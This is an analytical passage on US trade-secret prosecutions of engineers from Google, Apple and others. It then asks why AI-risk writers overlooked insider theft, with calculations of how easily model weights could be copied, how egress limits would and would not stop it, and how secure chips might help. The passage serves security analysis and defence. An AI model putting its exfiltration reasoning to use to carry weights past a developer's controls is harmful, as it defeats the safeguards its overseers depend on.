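Even so, at a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Levandowski is a counterexample for the theft counts. He took files from the same company to an American competitor, and the same prosecutors' office charged him with 33 counts. But his case began with a judge's referral after a famous lawsuit, and one counterexample cannot rule out a general tendency. Chhabria's doubt is more persuasive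 for the espionage counts. Prosecutors seem unlikely to have stretched the evidence of intent so far for an engineer who hoped to sell computers to the French government.

Ding's lawyers also claimed that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. Chhabria rejected the claim in June 2026 (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*).

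The department's publicity is a smaller sign that little had changed. When prosecutors announced Zhang's indictment in 2018, they described him in the headline as a former Apple employee. The headline on Ding's arrest in 2024, two years after Olsen had warned about harmful perceptions, began with the words "Chinese National". Headlines are weak evidence of how prosecutors choose their cases, but the department could easily have worded this one differently.

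The outcomes also follow a pattern that began before the initiative ended. A link to a foreign government is evidently hard to prove unless the defendant had arranged it before taking the files. Against UMC and Ding, the government proved theft but dropped or lost the charge that the theft was meant to help China. It lost the whole case against Fujian Jinhua and abandoned the one against Pangang. It succeeded on that charge against Zheng and against Xiang, whose new employer was a state institute.

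### Delays and penalties in four cases

Federal courts have sentenced four engineers and scientists in these cases: Levandowski, Zhang, Xiang and Ding. The delays below are in months, and Ding's is counted from his first upload.

| Defendant | Taking | Charge | Sentence | Taking to charge | Charge to sentence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levandowski | December 2015 | August 2019 | August 2020 | 44 | 12 | 18 months (pardoned, none served), $95,000 fine, $756,499 restitution |
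| Xiang | June 2017 | November 2019 | April 2022 | 29 | 29 | 29 months, $150,000 fine |
| Zhang | April 2018 | July 2018 | February 2024 | 2 | 67 | 120 days, $146,984 restitution |
| Ding | May 2022 to April 2023 | March 2024 | September 2026 | 21 | 30 | 12 months less a day, about $189,000 restitution, disputed fine |

The time between theft and sentencing varies little, from 51 months for Ding to 69 for Zhang. Quick detection did not lead to quick sentencing. Apple confronted Zhang within days, but he waited the longest to be sentenced. Levandowski was not charged for more than three and a half years, but he then pleaded guilty and was sentenced within a year.

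A criminal case can punish a thief and perhaps deter the next one, but in this industry four or five years is much too late to stop a competitor from using the files. When Chhabria sentenced Ding, the newest documents Ding had taken were more than three years old. Apple had abandoned its car project by the end of the month in which Zhang was sentenced.

The sentences do not follow the value of what was taken. Xiang had an 86-page description of a program that advises farmers on fertiliser, yet he received more than twice as long as Ding, who had 105 documents on some of the most valuable computing technology in the world. Xiang had admitted to conspiring to commit economic espionage and had spent 29 months in custody before his sentencing, while Ding remained free. Four cases are far too few to separate the effect of the charge from that of the judge, the plea or the loss figure. They also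 do not show the full range of sentences, because Walter Liew, an engineer convicted in the Pangang affair, received 15 years in 2014.

A bigger problem is that the table includes only people who were caught, charged and convicted. Chen is missing because his case has no known outcome, and Wang because he is in China. Cao and Huang are missing because prosecutors did not charge them, although their former employers sued them. The table also omits anyone whose employer never noticed the theft, or noticed and kept quiet.

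This affects the delays as well as the number of cases. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a theft that a company discovers after six will usually never appear in a table like this. The average delay between taking and charge in the table is 24 months. The true average, including thefts that nobody has found yet, must be longer.

The table also makes thieves look careless. Levandowski wiped his laptop a week after the download, Zhang emptied a database while on paternity leave, and Ding advertised his knowledge of Google's systems on stage. Xiang used his employer's network to search online about his worries of being accused. Such people are much more likely to be caught than someone who copies a few pages a week, resigns politely and waits a year before using the material. Even Ding, who copied roughly 280 pages a week, continued for almost a year.

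The same problem makes it impossible to tell from prosecutions how much of the theft is connected with China. Three of the four defendants took files with a Chinese employer or company in mind. But suppose ten engineers take secrets to Chinese companies and ten take them to American ones. If investigators look harder at the first group and catch five from it and one from the second, 83 percent of the resulting prosecutions will be linked to China, even though only half of the thefts were.

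Actual theft rates could differ between the groups, in either direction, and the cases would not show it. Prosecutors who use their past cases to decide where to look will find more cases of the same kind. To measure the actual rates, someone would have to check departing employees at random, wherever they were going, and publish how many had taken files. Companies have the logs to do this but little reason to publish the results.

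## What writers on AI risk made of the cases, 2014 to 2026

While the courts dealt with these thefts, other writers were discussing severe harms from advanced AI and how to prevent them. Several worried that someone would steal the technology. Because of the lawsuits, they could have read server logs, forensic reports and sworn testimony about how people had already stolen some of it. But three works from 2018 to 2020 that discuss the security of AI developers do not contain the names Waymo, Uber or Levandowski, or the phrase "trade secret", in their main text.

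The study of AI risk began before the thefts. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an early and influential book on the dangers of advanced AI, came out in 2014, the year before Levandowski downloaded Google's files. By the time Waymo sued in 2017, many people had a professional interest in how an AI company might lose control of its technology.

### Three texts that left the cases out

On 19 and 20 February 2017, Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin ran a workshop in Oxford on how bad actors might use AI. Waymo sued Uber three days after the workshop ended. The workshop led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Brundage, Avin and colleagues published in February 2018, the same month Waymo and Uber went to trial and settled.

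The 26 authors did consider theft. They warned that attackers who break into an AI system may steal its algorithms or its trained model, and that well-resourced actors could use espionage to obtain code that a developer had decided not to publish. They also described model extraction, in which someone sends a remote AI system many inputs and works out its parameters from the outputs. Hackers and model extractors are outsiders, and the authors did not explain how the spies would get the code.

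The paper mentions "insider threats" once, in an appendix, when discussing companies that keep an AI system on their own servers and let customers use it without giving them the code. It raises the concern that people inside such a company might misuse the system, but does not mention that one of them might leave with a copy.

Zabel and Muehlhauser, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, came closer to the subject in their 2019 post *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). They expected states and other actors to use increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks to steal intellectual property from leading AI projects. Such thefts might let malicious or careless people be the first to deploy very powerful AI. The thefts might also speed up a race between developers, leaving less time for safety research.

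Neither result depends on how the thief gets in. But Zabel and Muehlhauser defined information security as keeping out "unauthorized users, such as hackers". By that definition, Levandowski's download was not a security failure, because Google had authorised him to use the server.

The third text, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* by Brundage, Avin and 57 colleagues, came out in April 2020, a month after Levandowski agreed to plead guilty. It is mostly about how outsiders could check what AI developers claim about their systems. It mentions an "untrusted employee" who might see people's private information in training data, but it treats theft of the model as a separate risk and does not say who might commit it.

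They also wanted companies to cooperate on red teams, which are groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. They singled out autonomous vehicles as a field where this would be both attractive and difficult, because the companies compete fiercely and have intellectual property to protect. They gave no example, though Waymo v. Uber would have been a clear one.

| Text | "Apple" | "Insider" | Cases already public |
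|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues (2018) | Once, on privacy technology | Once on "insider threats", once on who feels included in public debate | Waymo v. Uber |
| Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) | Absent | Absent | Also Zhang, Chen, WeRide and Tesla |
| Brundage and colleagues (2020), main text | Only on Apple's credit card | Absent | Also the criminal cases against Levandowski and Xiang |

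Some of these omissions mean more than others. Zabel and Muehlhauser's post is short and describes no real hacking incidents either, so the absence of Waymo is weak evidence that they overlooked insiders in particular. The 2020 report is about a different problem, so readers wouldn't expect it to cover every theft.

The 2018 report on AI and security by Brundage and colleagues is the best test of whether writers on AI risk used these cases, because it cites many real events. These include the remote hacking of a Jeep, the hacking of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and the Islamic State's use of drones. The report also covers deepfakes, fake videos made by swapping faces, which only began to spread in late 2017, so Brundage and colleagues were evidently following the news that year. Yet it doesn't mention Waymo v. Uber, one of the biggest technology stories of 2017.

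The three texts are also not fully independent of one another. Ten people helped write both the 2018 and 2020 reports, and Zabel and Muehlhauser thanked staff at OpenAI and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where several of the ten worked. So the texts are better evidence about one circle of researchers than about everyone who wrote on AI risk. Government advisers, security companies and lawyers also wrote about AI, and some may well have discussed the cases.

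### A warning nineteen days before Ding's first upload

Jeffrey Ladish, whom Zabel and Muehlhauser had thanked for feedback on their post, later wrote a follow-up with Lennart Heim, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022). Ladish worked on the security team at Anthropic and Heim at GovAI, a research organisation. They warned that "advanced threat actors" would hack organisations to gain an edge in developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They expected the hackers to target the developers, their critical suppliers, and anyone else who held strategically important information.

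They published this on 2 May 2022. On 21 May, Linwei Ding began uploading Google's documents to his own account.

Ladish and Heim were right about the kind of company that would be a target. Google was developing advanced AI and designing chips to train it on, and Ding copied documents about those chips. But they described the threat as hacking, and Ding was an employee who did not need to hack anything. He copied text from documents he could already open and pasted it into a notes application.

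In the comments on Ladish and Heim's post, one person doubted that an ordinary small or medium-sized technology company could keep such work secure. Another thought it was probably possible with the right resources, but called this an untested hypothesis that somebody should investigate. This person added that if nobody can secure the development of advanced AI, many plans for making it safe will not work either.

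By then the hypothesis had had some testing. Google and Apple, two of the richest companies in the world, had put real effort into controlling who could open their files, and both still lost files to their own engineers. These losses suggest that money alone is not enough to secure advanced AI. They don't prove that securing it is impossible, since neither company had restricted its engineers as tightly as it could have.

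### Would weights have been harder to take?

One explanation for the silence is that the early cases were not known to involve model weights. Levandowski took circuit drawings and project documents, and Tesla accused Cao of taking source code. A writer worried about the theft of a powerful model might reasonably have thought lidar boards were irrelevant.

This explains the 2018 report better than it explains the later texts. When the report came out, Waymo v. Uber was the only one of these self-driving cases that was public, and by the time of the trial it was entirely about hardware. But even the 2018 report covered the theft of algorithms and datasets as well as weights. By the time Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote about AI-related intellectual property in general, Tesla had accused Cao of copying Autopilot code, which certainly falls into that category.

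How hard model weights would have been to carry away depends partly on their size. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, which take up about 6 GB at four bytes each. That is less than the 9.7 GB that Levandowski downloaded from Google in 2015. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which take up about 350 GB at two bytes each, or 36 times the size of his download.

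Even GPT-3, at 350 GB, would not have been very hard to copy. Levandowski had a storage device attached to his laptop for about eight hours. Copying GPT-3 in that time would have required about 12 megabytes a second, and an ordinary external hard drive of the time was several times faster. Using the model would have been harder than copying it. The AI chip that Nvidia launched in May 2020 had 40 GB of memory, so a thief would have needed at least nine chips just to hold the model.

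Size does give the defender one advantage, because a company can make model weights awkward to steal simply by limiting outbound traffic. The same limit does almost nothing to protect documents. Ding took about 14,000 pages, which at 3,000 characters a page is roughly 42 megabytes of plain text. GPT-3 is more than 8,000 times larger. If a company blocked anyone who sent out more than 1 GB in a day, Ding could still have sent all his text in one day. Someone stealing GPT-3 would have needed 350 days, about as long as Ding spent uploading.

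The files in the early cases differed from model weights, but the difference would not have protected a company with controls like Google's in 2015. A department head with a password and a hard drive could have taken GPT-2 at least as easily as the lidar files.

### Other reasons for the silence

The early cases also looked like fights between companies, and that explanation fits the texts better than the difference in files does. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use as anything intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. If Uber got Waymo's lidar designs, Waymo might lose money, but nobody became less safe. The authors were also a little suspicious of commercial secrecy, and warned against using the danger of misuse as an excuse to publish less when the real reason was competition. Writers who saw corporate secrecy mainly as an obstacle to research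 were unlikely to study trade secret lawsuits for lessons about safety.

The explanation that self-driving cars seemed separate from AI in general is less convincing, because the 2018 and 2020 papers both used them as a standard example of AI. The 2018 paper described a car misreading an altered stop sign and terrorists using autonomous vehicles to deliver explosives. The 2020 paper gave the example of a regulator tracing the cause of a crash. Both treated the cars as something that might crash or be hacked, and contained much less about the companies that made them and had files worth stealing. The explanation may work better for Zabel and Muehlhauser, who were concerned with AI powerful enough to transform the world and did not mention cars.

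Machine learning researchers also published most of their work, so there was little point in stealing it. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that many papers came with source code and that other people reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 but released it that November, so a thief would have been less than nine months ahead of everyone else.

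But self-driving companies did not publish their designs, which should have made them more interesting to anyone studying theft. The 2018 paper noted that even among open researchers, many groups published an algorithm without the settings needed to make it work well, or left out a crucial step in preparing the data. A thief would look for such details in an employee's notes. The document that Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing contained similar information, including a list of problems that Google's engineers had already solved.

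The writers' own words best support the explanation that they expected the main thieves to be states. Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that security experts who cared about catastrophic risk would concentrate more than others on resisting state actors. A state's hackers have to break in from outside, so the natural defences are well-maintained software, strong logins and encryption. Google's defences did not stop Levandowski, who had permission to log in. State and insider threats also overlap, because a government can recruit an employee or offer him a job, as a Chinese state institute did with Xiang.

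Another reason may be that when employees appear in these reports, they are usually there to stop a company from doing something wrong. The 2018 paper suggested studying protections for whistleblowers, and in 2020 Brundage and colleagues wanted employees to feel comfortable raising concerns about unsafe practices. Writers who hoped that engineers would keep their employers honest may not have thought of them as potential thieves.

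### Was the neglect reasonable?

These writers were arguably right to give the cases little attention, because the thefts did limited damage as far as anyone could show. Alsup thought Uber's lidar would probably differ from Waymo's, Tesla never sued XMotors, and Apple gave up on its car.

A reader of Ladish and Heim's post on the forum LessWrong made a similar point about AI research as a whole, arguing that very little of the research that makes AI more capable spreads through espionage. This was probably true in 2022, when researchers could learn from one another legally by reading papers and changing jobs. Urmson's years of experience on Google's self-driving project were probably worth more to Aurora than a folder of circuit drawings would have been. The reader accepted that nobody should leak an AI system whose goals conflict with those of people.

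Security experts were also scarce. Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated in 2019 that work on catastrophic risks, mostly in AI, had demand for about 3 to 15 of them. With so few people, it makes sense to start with the worst threat. If employees stole files ten times as often as states did, but each theft by a state did a thousand times as much harm, states would account for 99 percent of the expected harm. A small team could then safely leave employee theft to the company's lawyers.

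But this argument assumes that what employees take is less dangerous than what states take. If an employee takes the weights of a powerful model and sells them to a state, the harm is the same as if the state had hacked the company. If the frequencies stayed the same, employees would then account for 91 percent of the expected harm. The risk from employees depends on whether they can reach the dangerous files, and in the early cases engineers could reach almost everything. Wang's job was to help label objects, and he allegedly left Apple with the project's entire source code.

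The claim that the thefts did little damage is also less certain than it sounds. An independent expert made an adverse finding about Uber's software, and AllRide lost so much evidence that nobody established whether it had used WeRide's code. In most of the cases, nobody outside the companies knows what happened to the files, so outsiders cannot rule out harm.

The same method would work on model weights with few changes. Someone with permission logs in, copies the files, moves them to a personal device and resigns, and the company finds out later. Slow discovery would do more damage, though. A competitor with stolen weights and enough chips could have been running the model for most of the 299 days that Google took to find Levandowski's download, while one with a stolen lidar drawing would still have had to build the lidar. Courts would also be less useful. Waymo's lawyers could inspect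 Uber's lidar, but an American judge cannot make a developer in another country delete a model.

In one respect, model weights are easier to protect from employees than anything in the early cases. Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2018 that special chips might prevent anyone from copying a trained model without first deleting the original, and in 2020 proposed chips that could guarantee a model never leaves the hardware. They cited a test in which researchers trained a small neural network inside a protected area of an ordinary processor. Each pass through the data took 12.9 minutes instead of 12.3, about 5 percent longer, and final accuracy fell from 92.4 to 90.8 percent.

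At the time, only general-purpose processors had such protected areas. The specialised chips that developers increasingly used for large models did not, and adding them to every new chip design could be very expensive. Still, such a chip would stop an engineer with a hard drive as well as a foreign hacker, though neither group of authors presented it as a defence against employees.

Securing the weights would not have stopped Ding. A chip can use weights without anyone seeing them, but engineers have to read design documents, and anyone who can read a document can copy it, if necessary by photographing the screen. A developer that secured its weights perfectly would therefore still have to trust its staff with most of its know-how.

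### What the court records could have added

Even if it was reasonable to focus on states, the cases could have improved the advice in these texts. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues recommended audit trails for AI in safety-critical uses, which are records of how a system was built and run that would help outsiders hold its developer to account. But as Google found with Levandowski, records prevent a theft only if somebody checks them while the employee is still there.

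Open Philanthropy had been looking for a security expert since February 2018, without success. Zabel and Muehlhauser were rightly careful about whom they hired, because the new person would have sensitive information and know the weak points of its systems. But the engineers in these cases were established employees, and a background check at hiring could not have covered what they did later. Levandowski was running the lidar team when he took the files, Zhang had been at Apple for more than two years, and Ding had joined Google about three years before his first upload.

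The 2020 paper also recommended that AI companies tell one another about incidents. It noted that a company has little reason to do this, because it suffers the embarrassment while others benefit, and proposed anonymous reporting through a neutral third party. It defined an incident as harmful or potentially harmful behaviour by an AI system, so a theft by an employee would not have counted. Yet theft was the one kind of incident that court cases had already made public despite companies' reluctance. Google was unlikely to volunteer its own engineer's low opinion of the stolen data, for example, but Uber's lawyers made it public.

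For these writers, the hardest problem the cases raise is secrecy inside a company. The 2020 authors wanted employees to know the scope of their employer's AI work, including how it divided its computing power, so that they could object to anything unsafe. Apple kept its car project from most of its staff, while Google left many of the documents that Ding took open to a huge number of employees. A developer could tell all its staff what it was building but give the weights and design documents only to those who needed them. The other employees could then object to a dangerous project, but they would have to take the company's word for how it was run.
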